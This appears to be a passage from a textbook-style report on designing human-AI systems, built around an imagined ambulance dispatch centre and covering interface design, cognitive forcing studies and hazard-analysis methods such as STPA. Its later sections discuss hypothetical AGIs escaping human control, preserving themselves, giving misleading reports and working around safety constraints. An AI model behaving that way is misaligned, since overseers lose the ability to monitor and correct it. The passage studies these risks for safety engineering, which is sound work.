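A simulated night shift can also show how much dispatchers depend on the room they work in. Suppose the centre has a wall board with a magnetic tag for each ambulance, and dispatchers move the tag whenever a vehicle leaves or becomes free. Nobody has to remember where forty ambulances are. The board is an external memory, and also a shared workspace because everyone can see it. The supervisor may notice from across the room that the northern district has no tags left, without being asked to check.

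| Feature | Cognitive work it carries | Example at the dispatch centre |
|---|---|---|
| Shared board | Remembering | The tags record where each ambulance is |
| Room layout | Noticing, and passing on news | Dispatchers for neighbouring districts sit together and hear each other's radio traffic |
| Alarm | Choosing what to attend to | A tone sounds when a life-threatening call has waited a minute without a vehicle |
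| Physical or software limit | Deciding | Software removes an ambulance from the list while it is in the workshop, so nobody has to rule it out |

Each feature has drawbacks. A software limit, for instance, also applies in cases its designer did not foresee. If the software let dispatchers send only crews trained in resuscitation to a heart attack, they could not send a nearer first-aid crew ahead.

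An AI could replace the dispatch board by keeping vehicle positions in its own database. Its records would probably be more accurate, since people sometimes forget to move a tag. But if a dispatcher has to look up each position, she will see only the ones she thinks to check. She also no longer moves the tag herself, which helped her register that the vehicle had gone. A large screen showing the AI's data to the whole room would restore the shared view, but dispatchers still wouldn't be moving the tags.

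Overheard talk is harder to replace. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* cites field research by Luff and Heath on transport control, in which people stayed alert to colleagues' work while apparently absorbed in their own. An AI that transcribes every call might match two reports of the same crash sooner than any listener, and alert the two dispatchers who took them. Had those two talked to each other instead, a third dispatcher whose ambulance was about to pass the junction would have overheard them and offered to send it. With the AI, she gets an alert only if the designers foresaw that she might need one. Before removing the board or separating the desks, the centre could spend a week recording each time someone acts on something they saw or overheard.

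Each alarm takes attention away from the others, and the number that people can handle varies during a shift. Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting alerts on a submarine to the crew's load. Software would estimate the load from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships. It would hold back low-value alerts when the load is high and let more alerts through when the submarine's communications leave it more open to cyberattack. The dispatch centre could similarly hold back maintenance reminders while emergency calls are waiting. Conklin and colleagues have not tested whether such estimates predict how well people review alerts. They would also keep every hidden alert for audit and regularly make people review a sample, because crews may come to trust the filter too much.

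### Ecological interface design

In 1992 Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out ecological interface design, an approach to designing displays. A conventional control-room display gives one reading for each sensor, and the operator has to work out what the readings mean together. An ecological display shows the limits of the work, including the relationships between readings, which designers take from the abstraction hierarchy. Operators can then handle routine work largely by looking. In an unforeseen situation, they can still see which limits apply and reason about what to do.

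In 1996, Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente published a controlled comparison in which six people spent about six months controlling a simulated plant that heated water in two tanks. Three had a conventional display of the plant's components, and three had an ecological display that also showed how water and energy balanced in each tank. In routine operation, the two groups took about equally long on average, but times varied more with the conventional display. Six people is a very small sample, even over six months. The ecological display also contained more information, so any benefit could have come from that information, from its graphic form, or from both.

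At the dispatch centre, an ecological display might shade a map by how long the nearest free ambulance would take to reach each street, with red for anything over eight minutes. When the AI proposed a vehicle, the map would show how the shading would change if that vehicle left. The dispatcher could then judge the proposal by its effect on the district, without relying on the AI's stated confidence. If a bridge closed, she could enter the closure and see the far bank turn red, even if the centre had no procedure for that closure.

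The idea may work less well here than in a heating plant, where water and energy balances follow physical laws. Travel times are estimates, and outdated vehicle positions would make the map show cover that doesn't exist.

### Deliberate friction

A good display makes checking easier, but a busy person may still approve without checking. Some designers therefore add friction, a deliberate obstacle that makes the person think before going on. Researchers call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions. They were first used in medicine, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend friction for supervising AI agents.

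*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to decisions made with AI. It analysed results from 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In the simple designs, participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. One forcing design required them to ask for the suggestion, another required them to make their own choice before seeing it, and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

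| Result | No AI | AI with simple explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, meaning that participants followed the AI less often when it was wrong. But they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Their overall score was also practically the same as with the simple designs, so they must have lost about as much when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. Forcing is therefore most worthwhile where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a correct one. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives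 no reason to prefer an independent choice to a delay.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the simple ones, and liked and trusted them slightly but not significantly less. People who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. A dispatch centre that chose between two screens based on its dispatchers' preferences might therefore choose the more dangerous one.

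Requiring a written reason had a larger effect in one recent experiment. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. The main comparison included 129 students, who accepted or rejected each suggestion. About half, chosen at random, also had to explain each decision. Those who had to explain accepted 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 per cent for the rest, and were no less willing to accept the sound ones.

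Having to write reasons raised the median time for all eight decisions from 121 seconds to 297 among students who did not simply accept everything. If a dispatcher's 30-second check grew in the same proportion, to about 75 seconds, checking thirty proposals an hour would take her 37 minutes instead of 15. Many of the reasons were poor. One student accepted an invented theory because "extra evidence always nice", and some gave the same reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. The centre shouldn't treat a log full of reasons as proof of careful oversight, even if having to write them improves some decisions.

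Other experiments from 2026 are less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to steer their choices, for example towards a more expensive hotel with a lower rating. Without protection, they followed its steering 72 per cent of the time. A warning at the right moment reduced this to 54 per cent. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63 per cent, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. The experiment therefore gives no support for adding the reply, although with only 150 people in five groups it could have missed a moderate benefit. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to counter a biased AI in decisions about mental health emergencies.

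Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the effect of asking people questions about an AI's plan for a writing task. Some of the 214 participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. Those who looked for assumptions relied least on faulty output and reported no greater mental load, but participants found the what-if questions more helpful. The researchers recommend asking about assumptions, but the evidence is weak. Over-reliance was significantly lower with the assumptions questions than with the what-if questions, but not significantly lower than with no questions. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the odds of judging the output correctly were less than half as high with the assumptions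 questions as with no questions.

These results support using friction selectively. A dispatcher shouldn't have to wait 30 seconds, or write a sentence, before sending an ambulance to someone who has stopped breathing. The centre could instead require her to give a reason when she approves a proposal to make a patient wait, because an error in that decision may go unnoticed for half an hour. Having to think of a reason might help her notice that the AI ranked the woman with jaw pain too low.

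An independent choice can also reinforce a shared mistake. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, report that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage advice more when it matched their own judgement. If the dispatcher and the AI both underrate jaw pain, their agreement will make the mistake look safer. It is also unclear how long any of these effects last, because most studies of such methods cover a single session (de Jong, 2026, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*). Over many shifts, the dispatcher may start using stock phrases for her reasons.

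### When explanations help

Explanations work only if people use them to check the AI's answer, though they seem a gentler remedy than friction because they inform people without slowing them down. In the meal experiment, the explanation included a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, which was plainly visible in the picture. Participants could have caught the error by comparing the list with the picture, but with the simple designs they followed the AI in 64 per cent of these cases.

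In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as the result of weighing effort against benefit. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises their findings: explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the AI easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Suppose the AI recommends vehicle 12 to a dispatcher. A paragraph on how it weighed distance, traffic and crew skills takes longer to read than the map and gives the dispatcher nothing to check the recommendation against. "Four minutes away; position last updated nine minutes ago" takes two seconds to read and shows that the vehicle's position may be out of date.

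Fluent reasoning can also increase people's trust in an AI without helping them check its answers. *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people judged teaching situations with an AI that was sometimes wrong. When they saw only the AI's answer, the tutors followed its errors 66 per cent of the time and the lay people 76 per cent. When the AI gave written reasoning alone, the two groups no longer differed significantly, so fluent reasoning may cancel some of the advantage of expertise. This is uncertain, because the tutors did rely less on the AI than the lay people when the relevant words were also highlighted.

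The form of the advice may matter more than any explanation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment similar to dispatch work, in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI gave them instructions, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, but their decisions stayed unbiased when a similarly biased AI only flagged a feature of the case.

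This suggests that the dispatch centre's AI should sometimes display "breathless, aged 61, pain in the jaw" and leave the ranking to a person. But people who can easily ignore a wrong flag may also ignore a correct one. The centre would have to test whether flags still help dispatchers notice serious cases they would otherwise miss.

### Operating conditions

Even well-presented advice from an AI may be worthless outside the conditions the AI was built and tested for. Engineers of self-driving cars call these conditions the operational design domain, which may cover certain roads, speeds and weather. Other kinds of AI need a similar definition that includes the surroundings as well as the type of case.

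*Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a white paper from CIEHF, the British professional body for ergonomics, describes clinics in Thailand that adopted a Google Health AI to check photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The AI had been about as accurate as specialists on stored images, but lighting in the clinics varied from room to room and spoiled some photographs. The AI rejected many images that human readers could judge. Staff retook photographs several times, patients waited longer, and some had to see a specialist unnecessarily. Patients also queued when the internet connection slowed.

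Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, and the rejections were at least obvious. A person could have read many of the rejected images, so passing them quickly to a human reader might have prevented much of the harm. Other failures are harder to see. CIEHF also mentions a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was significantly less accurate in an independent test than in its original validation.

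For each condition, designers need to specify the limit, how people will find out that the AI has crossed it, and what happens next. The dispatch centre's list might begin as follows, though the centre would have to set the limits through its own tests.

| Condition | Limit | How people find out | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle data | Position less than two minutes old | Software checks the age and greys out the vehicle | The AI stops proposing it until the crew reports its position |
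| Network | The AI answers within three seconds | A timer sets off a tone | Dispatchers assign vehicles by hand |
| Lighting | A caller's video is bright enough to judge breathing | Software measures the brightness | The call-taker asks questions instead |
| Type of case | No major incidents | The supervisor declares one | Dispatchers handle that incident; the AI continues with other calls |

Software can measure the first three conditions, but a person has to recognise a major incident. Some limits have no clear sign. If callers begin to describe a new illness, the AI may rank them badly for weeks while every indicator stays green. Dispatchers may not notice this from experience either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* is about how physicians, in the words of its full title, "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions". The centre should therefore have an analyst compare the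 AI's rankings with what ambulance crews find, and suspend the AI for any type of call where the two diverge.

Several limits also tend to be exceeded at once. A storm can bring down the network, make vehicle positions out of date and double the number of calls, so the AI may stop when dispatchers have the least time to take over its work. They will then need a record of where the ambulances were a minute ago that does not depend on the network. The old wall board can provide this if someone has kept its tags up to date.

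## Finding hazards in the whole system, including those of highly capable AI

A list of operating conditions deals with one limit at a time, but patients can come to harm while every limit holds. Suppose the AI assigns vehicle 12 to a man with chest pain. The dispatcher overrides it and sends vehicle 7, because she knows a shortcut. The AI is designed to count a vehicle as free until its crew confirms an order. A few seconds later, before the crew of vehicle 7 has confirmed, the AI sends them to a child with a fever. The crew obeys the latest order, as its rules require. The alert for unconfirmed orders stays silent, because the crew has confirmed one. The dispatcher doesn't realise that nobody is now driving to the man.

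Nothing broke in this case, and nobody disobeyed a rule. Engineers who look for hazards with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) list the ways each component can fail and work out the consequences. Their analysis would include a dead radio and a crashed server, but not this accident. McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, criticise FMEA for examining components, processes and failures in isolation.

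*Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis* (Winter, Downer and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar hazard in a swarm of 20 small robots that engineers are developing to carry belongings in a public cloakroom. An earlier risk analysis found that the robots, which react to each other and to their surroundings, might gather in front of a fire exit. This could happen even if every robot passed all its tests. FMEA remains useful for the robots' batteries and the ambulances' radios, because those parts can themselves fail.

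### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, developed an alternative model, STAMP, which treats accidents as failures of control. It describes a system as a set of controllers that keep a process within safety constraints, conditions the system must never violate. Waterson and colleagues add that in this model, feedback keeps the system in balance while it continually adapts to changes in itself and its surroundings. A centre that was safe in January may therefore be unsafe by June, even if nobody has decided to change anything.

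Leveson built System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards, on this model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) follows her 2018 handbook with John Thomas and divides the analysis into four stages. A team can start STPA early enough to influence a system's design, or apply it to a system already in use.

**Losses and hazards.** The team first agrees on the losses it wants to prevent. For the dispatch centre, these might be a patient's death or injury through delay, and injury to a crew member or another road user. The team then names the hazards, which are system states that can lead to these losses. Two examples are a patient in danger with no suitable vehicle on the way, and a whole district with no ambulance within reach.

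**The control structure.** The team then draws who controls what, and what each controller learns in return. The diagram for the centre might contain these loops:

| Controller | What it controls, and how | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The centre, through standards and inspections | Incident reports; response times |
| Managers | Staff and AI, through shifts, targets and the supplier's contract | Audits; near misses |
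| Supervisor | Dispatchers and AI, by moving staff or suspending the AI for one type of call | Override log; length of the queue |
| Dispatcher | AI and crews, by approving, overriding or using the radio | Vehicle positions; confirmations |
| AI | Crews, through orders and routes | Vehicle positions; confirmations; overrides |

The table already shows that the dispatcher and the AI can both give orders to the same crew, which is a problem. In the case of the man with chest pain, the AI needed immediate feedback about the override but received none.

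**Unsafe control actions.** Analysts now take each action in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "override the AI's vehicle assignment", the results might be:

| How the override is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The AI's vehicle has to cross a bridge that has just closed, and the dispatcher lets the order stand. |
| Given when it does harm | She replaces a good choice with a vehicle that a colleague has promised to a baby who has stopped breathing. |
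| Given too early or too late | She chooses a crew before the caller mentions that the patient needs resuscitation. Or she changes vehicles after the first has driven for six minutes, and the second starts from further away. |
| Stopped too soon or kept too long | The override lapses before the crew reaches the patient, and the AI sends the vehicle elsewhere. Or the vehicle stays reserved after the job is over, and its district has no cover. |

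The last row applies only to actions that continue for some time. Most people would think of an override as a single key press, so the designers may never have decided how long it should remain in force. Working through the four types forces them to decide.

**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the team works out what could cause each unsafe action. A controller acts on its picture of the process, and that picture may be wrong because feedback is missing, late or misleading. The dispatcher may let the order stand because only a colleague behind an acoustic panel knows that the bridge is closed. She may know about the bridge but hesitate because she hasn't chosen a vehicle by hand for months. Or she may hurry because her managers reward speed. The team must also consider correct actions that have no effect, such as the override that the AI undid.

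Analysts can turn each scenario into a constraint that someone can test. The periods in the next table are only examples.

| Place | Scenario | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The AI reassigns a vehicle before its crew has confirmed the dispatcher's order. | The AI must not reassign a vehicle that a dispatcher has chosen until she releases it or the crew reports the job finished. |
| Person | A dispatcher out of practice defers to the AI against her own judgement. | Nobody may supervise the AI alone without having assigned vehicles by hand in the past month. |
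| Organisation | Managers rank dispatchers by how fast they clear proposals. | Managers must not use any measure of speed that counts checking or overriding against a dispatcher. |
| Environment | A panel keeps news of a closed road from the next desk. | News of a closed road must reach every desk within a minute, even when the network is down. |

A usability test of the override key could have led to the first constraint, but would probably not have led to the third. STPA is useful for human systems integration mainly because it covers the bonus scheme and the software in the same analysis, and the team can give each constraint to someone with the power to enforce it.

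The method can take a lot of work. If the centre's five controllers had six actions each, the team would have 30 × 4 = 120 possibilities to consider, and many would need several scenarios. The results also depend on the diagram, so analysts who left out the managers would miss the bonus scheme. STPA does not estimate how likely any scenario is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want analysts to combine scenarios of how a hazard leads to harm with estimates of likelihood and severity. A centre that can fix only ten of its scenarios this year will need such estimates, even rough ones, to choose which ones.

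### The Functional Resonance Analysis Method and AcciMap

Erik Hollnagel, who co-developed the idea of joint cognitive systems, has complained that most risk assessment methods are decades old and no longer suit today's systems. His Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from ordinary work, which varies constantly because people adjust it to circumstances. Analysts describe each function by six aspects: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses, what guides it and how much time it has. They then examine how its output varies from day to day and what happens when several variations combine.

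On a stormy night, call-takers ask fewer questions so that the next caller doesn't have to wait. Crews report themselves free while still cleaning the vehicle because they want to help. Dispatchers approve proposals faster than usual. Each adjustment is sensible and usually helps. Together, they may lead the AI to rank a patient using sparse notes and assign a vehicle that can't leave yet, and the dispatcher may approve too quickly to notice. Hollnagel compares this to resonance, in which small movements reinforce each other and become a large one. Banning any one of the adjustments could make matters worse, so analysts look for ways to dampen their combined effect. For example, crews could have a second key that means "free in five minutes".

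Investigators use Jens Rasmussen's AcciMap to analyse accidents that have already happened. They write the accident at the bottom of a chart and trace its causes upwards through the equipment, the people on the spot, their managers, the company, the regulators and the government, drawing arrows from each cause to its effects. According to Waterson and colleagues, investigators have used such charts in healthcare and for outdoor and chemical accidents. An AcciMap of the Medicare breach would have the exposed files near the bottom. The mailbox that staff checked once a day would be above them, followed by OpenAI's 29 days of checking and, at the top, the absence of a legal deadline for reporting.

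| Method | Where analysts start | When it is the better choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Losses to prevent | A team is designing or changing a system and needs requirements | No likelihoods; misses any controller left off the diagram |
| FRAM | Work on ordinary days | The system exists, and people's everyday adjustments matter more than anyone's orders | Needs long observation; yields fewer ready-made requirements |
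| AcciMap | One accident | Investigators have to show what managers, regulators and governments contributed | Needs an accident; hindsight can make a distant cause look decisive |

The dispatch centre would use STPA before it buys the AI, FRAM after some months of using it, and AcciMap if a patient dies. Macrae's SOTEC categories could serve as a checklist throughout. The methods overlap, and a small centre might manage well enough with STPA and regularly asking night-shift staff how they actually work.

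### Extending the methods to artificial general intelligence

The centre's AI does one job, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do about the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can, including some that its designers never planned. In *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Salmon, Hancock and Carden (2019) argue that human factors specialists can help to control AGI. They expect the danger to come from its competence, because it may find more efficient ways to reach a goal, devise its own strategies or develop new goals. In one of their examples, an AGI with the task of preventing HIV kills everyone who carries the virus. Like the AI that sent vehicle 7 to the child, it would be doing what somebody told it to, but on a vastly larger scale.

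Salmon and colleagues' procedure resembles STPA. Analysts model a field's existing controls, add an AGI's likely behaviour to the model and look for risks. Where a control is missing, they design one and run the model again to see whether the risk has gone. Salmon and colleagues want three sets of controls developed and tested immediately. They say less about who would apply the controls than about the controls themselves, so the last column of this table gives only the obvious candidates.

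| Controls | Examples | Who could apply them |
|---|---|---|
| On those who design and develop AGI | Duties to create safe systems | Governments; the companies' own boards |
| Inside the AGI | "Common sense", morals, operating procedures, decision rules | Developers |
| In the wider system where the AGI works | Regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, infrastructure | Regulators, professional bodies, employers |

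The gap matters because Leveson holds that a constraint protects nobody until a controller enforces it. *Engineering a Safer World*, a forum post named after Leveson's book, quotes her on this point. She prefers companies to take responsibility for safety themselves and wants government to step in where they are unwilling or unable. She also warns of time lags in control, since new standards can take years. The centre's AI model might be updated several times between a problem and the rule that addresses it.

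Some of the missing controllers have begun to appear. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research note that California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both address loss of control and place obligations on developers, as would a bill before the US Senate. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) connects this legal term with Leveson's model: control is lost when a system leaves its safety constraints despite controls meant to keep it within them, as happened on a small scale in the case of the man with chest pain.

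Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021), in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, identified 15 categories of existing human factors methods and considered each one using Prometheus, an imaginary AGI from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, as a test case. They concluded that all of them could contribute to the design of an AGI, though some would need extending. An exercise like this can show that a method can be applied to an AGI, but not that using it would have made Prometheus safe.

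In 2023, Salmon and nine other human factors researchers each gave their views on the risks of AGI and what their field could do about them. Several feared that AGI could threaten humanity's survival, even if it were built with good intentions, by pursuing a badly defined goal. Others mentioned malicious use, the loss of work and purpose, and the concentration of wealth among the owners of AI. They recommended that human factors specialists join development teams, publish where computer scientists will read them, and apply methods such as STPA, FRAM and cognitive work analysis throughout an AGI's life cycle.

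They disagreed on some points. Nancy Cooke rejected the premise and preferred narrow AI that complements people. Mary Cummings worried more about people who already treat chatbots as if they were AGI. Peter Hancock thought that companies would ignore human factors whenever it threatened their profits, and that AI would in any case develop too fast for professional standards to keep up.

### A road network and a combat aircraft

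The same group has also applied its methods to specific imaginary systems. McLean and colleagues invented MILTON, an AGI that manages all road transport in one Australian state around 2050. Its goals are safety, efficiency, a healthy environment and a sound economy. It controls signs, surveillance and driverless vehicles, which share the roads with cars that people still drive. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists supervises it.

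The researchers developed this world in three online workshops. They drew an abstraction hierarchy for it, using a STAMP control structure that colleagues had made of Australia's present road system. Six of them then spent two days drawing three networks: the tasks, the people and machines that perform them, and the information they use. To find risks, they "broke" the links one at a time and worked out what would follow. In one case, MILTON can no longer communicate with its driverless vehicles. In another, road-monitoring results never reach the task of managing public relations. The method is called EAST Broken Links, after the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork framework that supplies the networks.

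The analysts identified 363 risks to MILTON's goals. They also found risks beyond those goals, in which MILTON removes itself from human control, mismanages public relations or acts to preserve itself. The total is a poor measure of how dangerous MILTON would be, because it depends on how many links the analysts drew and how finely they divided the consequences. The method is also better suited to finding failures of communication than loss of control, because a broken link represents information that fails to arrive, and an AGI that escapes control may have excellent information.

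The group's other case is an uncrewed combat aircraft with an AGI. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022), in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, used an abstraction hierarchy instead of networks and disabled its entries one by one. They judged that the most critical risks came from the AGI pursuing its goals at the expense of other things the system should value, or becoming too intelligent for people to manage, rather than from poor performance.

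Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, combined both techniques on the same aircraft and sorted the results into five categories:

- sub-optimal performance
- goal alignment
- super-intelligence
- over-control
- enfeeblement

Salmon and colleagues think that the armed forces can manage most risks of poor performance through their existing design processes. The other four categories of risk need new controls, and conventional safety management has no experience with risks of goal alignment or super-intelligence. In a dispatch centre, a goal alignment failure would be an AI that meets its response-time target perfectly by leaving remote villages without cover. Dividing the risks this way is probably the most useful result of the series, because it shows buyers of advanced AI roughly which risks existing safety departments can handle, and why those departments' approval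 doesn't cover the rest.

The aircraft study proposes the three sets of controls from 2019 as the remedy. UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* describes a publicly funded three-year project to design and test controls in each set. Tests in a model can show that a control has no one to operate it or conflicts with another control, but they are less reliable for predicting whether an AGI would comply with it.

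### Controllers that cannot see or constrain

A control structure consists of controllers that observe a process and act on it. Controllers may be unable to do either with an AGI, because it may act faster than anyone can follow, give misleading reports, or find channels missing from the diagram. Scott McLean, who led the work on MILTON, has suggested that hierarchical methods such as STAMP may not fit future technologies, which will probably look more like networks. He adds that most of the field's methods give a static picture and take a long time to apply, while an AGI would keep changing. Gemma Read, another member of the group, doubts that people could directly monitor or control a mature AGI through the interfaces that human developers design.

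Whether people can constrain an AI is no more certain. *Controlling AGI Risk*, a forum post, observes that society's controls rely on human attributes. The prospect of prison, a fine or disgrace cannot be relied on to deter an AI. Salmon and colleagues accept that this is true of present controls, many of which depend on people's consciousness, emotions and morals. More hopefully, the post also points out that any agent needs sensors, actuators and signals between them to act, and people can restrict it at each of these. This works for an AI that can reach only the ambulances' order screens, but less well for one with general internet access, because there are too many places to guard.

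STPA is still useful despite these doubts, because analysts use it to look for inadequate control, such as a loop without feedback. In the Medicare case, a control structure would have shown that neither OpenAI nor the government had a working way to notice what the agent was doing. Analysts can also draw the AI as a controller and the people as part of what it controls, which already fairly describes an ambulance crew that takes orders from an AI.

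The method reaches a limit when analysts can no longer list what the AI might do, because the four types of unsafe action apply to actions that somebody has named. An AGI that invents new actions, or that understands the safety constraints and works around them, would make any such list incomplete in ways the analysts could not estimate. If they cannot find a constraint that people could enforce, the sensible conclusion is that nobody should give the AI that role. This prohibition belongs to the first set of controls, those on developers, and has to take effect before the system exists.

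Hypothetical systems also have no incident data, so nobody can count how many of MILTON's 363 risks would occur, or how many real ones the analysts missed. The researchers who imagined MILTON also identified its risks, so the results are likely to reflect what they already feared. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021), an earlier review by members of the group, found few studies of the subject and little formal modelling. The newer work adds formal modelling, but the system it models is still hypothetical.

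The researchers reply that waiting for data would mean acting too late. Salmon and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the next decade or so would be critical, and that trying to catch up with the technology later could contribute to human extinction. McLean and colleagues add that road authorities responded slowly to the risks of mobile phones and driverless cars, and that an AGI for roads might spread quickly because so many people die on the roads. The economics of design also support their argument, since adding a constraint costs least before the system is built.

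This is a good reason to begin the analysis early, but it doesn't make the results more accurate. The researchers could test their methods on the AI agents that companies already use. One team could apply STPA or EAST Broken Links to an agent before its release and record the hazards it predicts, and another could later compare them with the incidents that occurred. These agents are far less capable than MILTON, so success with them would not prove that the methods work for AGI, but repeated failure to predict what they do would be a strong reason to distrust the methods on more capable systems.

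## Carrying human requirements through engineering and testing

Hazard analysis produces constraints on the dispatch centre's AI, such as that it must not reassign a vehicle a dispatcher has chosen. The role specification and the interdependence table add further requirements. None of these requirements has any effect unless someone writes it into the contract, defends it when money runs short, and tests whether the supplier has met it.

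Projects often neglect that last step. Singh and Szajnfarber's *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025) observes that testing has focused on the technical product's performance and reliability, not on its integration with the people who operate it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists HSI among the shortcomings of AI testing in the US Air Force.

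### From a plan to testable requirements

An HSI plan lists what the team needs to find out about people, when, and which design decisions must wait for the answers. Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich (2026) describe a four-step process of this kind in *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*. Their project at the German Aerospace Center concerns a cockpit screen from which a fighter pilot would direct several uncrewed aircraft with the help of an AI planner.

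They first studied how pilots manage missions today, through interviews, workshops, visits to training courses and a work domain analysis. Next they listed human factors questions about the people, the technology and the organisation, including who may decide in which situation. They then developed a mock-up of the screen, using an abstraction hierarchy they had drawn up with German Air Force pilots. Finally, pilots evaluated the mock-up in a workshop.

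The pilots liked the icons and progress bars that summarised each mission plan. They found the risk information too detailed and would have preferred a map to the text-based schedule of tasks. They also wanted to give the AI standing instructions, such as keeping half of the uncrewed aircraft within a certain distance. Learning this from a mock-up costs less than learning it from finished software that cannot accept such an instruction.

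A workshop of this kind shows what pilots want, but not how well they would perform, and the meal experiment gave reason not to confuse the two. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues recommend that projects set measurable human factors goals at the start and schedule repeated evaluations. The dispatch centre could turn its wishes into goals like these:

| Wish | Requirement the centre can test |
|---|---|
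| Dispatchers know the state of the region | When a simulation stops without warning, they can name every district without a free ambulance, nine times out of ten |
| The AI is easy to correct | A dispatcher who is talking to a caller can replace a proposed vehicle within ten seconds |
| The centre can work without the AI | A night shift assigns vehicles by hand for two hours without exceeding the permitted waiting times |

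The team should record each requirement together with the analysis that produced it. Anyone who later wants to drop the requirement to save money can then see which hazard would return.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that a requirement must be testable in practice as well as in principle. Suppose the centre requires dispatchers to catch most of the AI's wrong rankings, and the AI ranks one call in 500 wrongly. Testers would need 50,000 calls to observe 100 of these errors, which would take one dispatcher almost 1,700 hours in the simulator at 30 calls an hour. The centre would have to plant errors instead, so the contract must require the supplier to make this possible.

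### A cheaper screen that costs more

Requirements compete for money, often with requirements from other HSI domains. Suppose a supplier offers the centre two screens for reviewing the AI's proposals. The cheaper one shows only a list, so the dispatcher has to open a second window to see the map and the age of each vehicle position.

| | Full screen | Cheaper screen |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | €900,000 | €500,000 |
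| Time to check one proposal | 30 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Initial training for each dispatcher | 2 days | 5 days |
| Refresher training each year after the first | 1 day | 2 days |

At 120 proposals an hour, checking proposals on the full screen takes 120 × 30 = 3,600 seconds, which would fully occupy one dispatcher. With the earlier ceiling of 70 per cent, the centre needs 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 dispatchers, rounded up to two. Checking on the cheaper screen takes 5,400 seconds, so the centre needs 1.5 ÷ 0.7 = 2.14 dispatchers, rounded up to three.

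If the centre is this busy for 12 hours a day, the third post adds 84 hours a week, or 2.33 people working 36 hours each. At €45,000 a person, that costs €105,000 a year. A training day costs €250 for each of the centre's 40 dispatchers, so the extra training costs €30,000 in the first year and €10,000 in each later year. In total, the cheaper screen adds €135,000 to running costs in the first year and €115,000 in each later year. The total extra cost exceeds the €400,000 saving during the fourth year and reaches €940,000 over eight years.

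The centre could keep the saving by not hiring anyone. By the same queueing formula, a proposal would then wait an average of 58 seconds before anyone looked at it, compared with 10 seconds for two dispatchers with the full screen. The centre would avoid paying for more staff at the expense of safety, and the loss of safety would not appear in any budget.

The answer depends heavily on the number of calls. At 90 proposals an hour, two dispatchers are enough with either screen. The cheaper screen adds only €100,000 in training over eight years, so it is the better purchase if dispatchers make no more mistakes with it than with the other. The HSI team should therefore time real dispatchers on mock-ups of both screens before the centre signs a contract. It should also show the whole calculation to one person who is responsible for both the purchase and the staffing, because a purchasing manager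 who is responsible only for the price has a strong incentive to choose the list.

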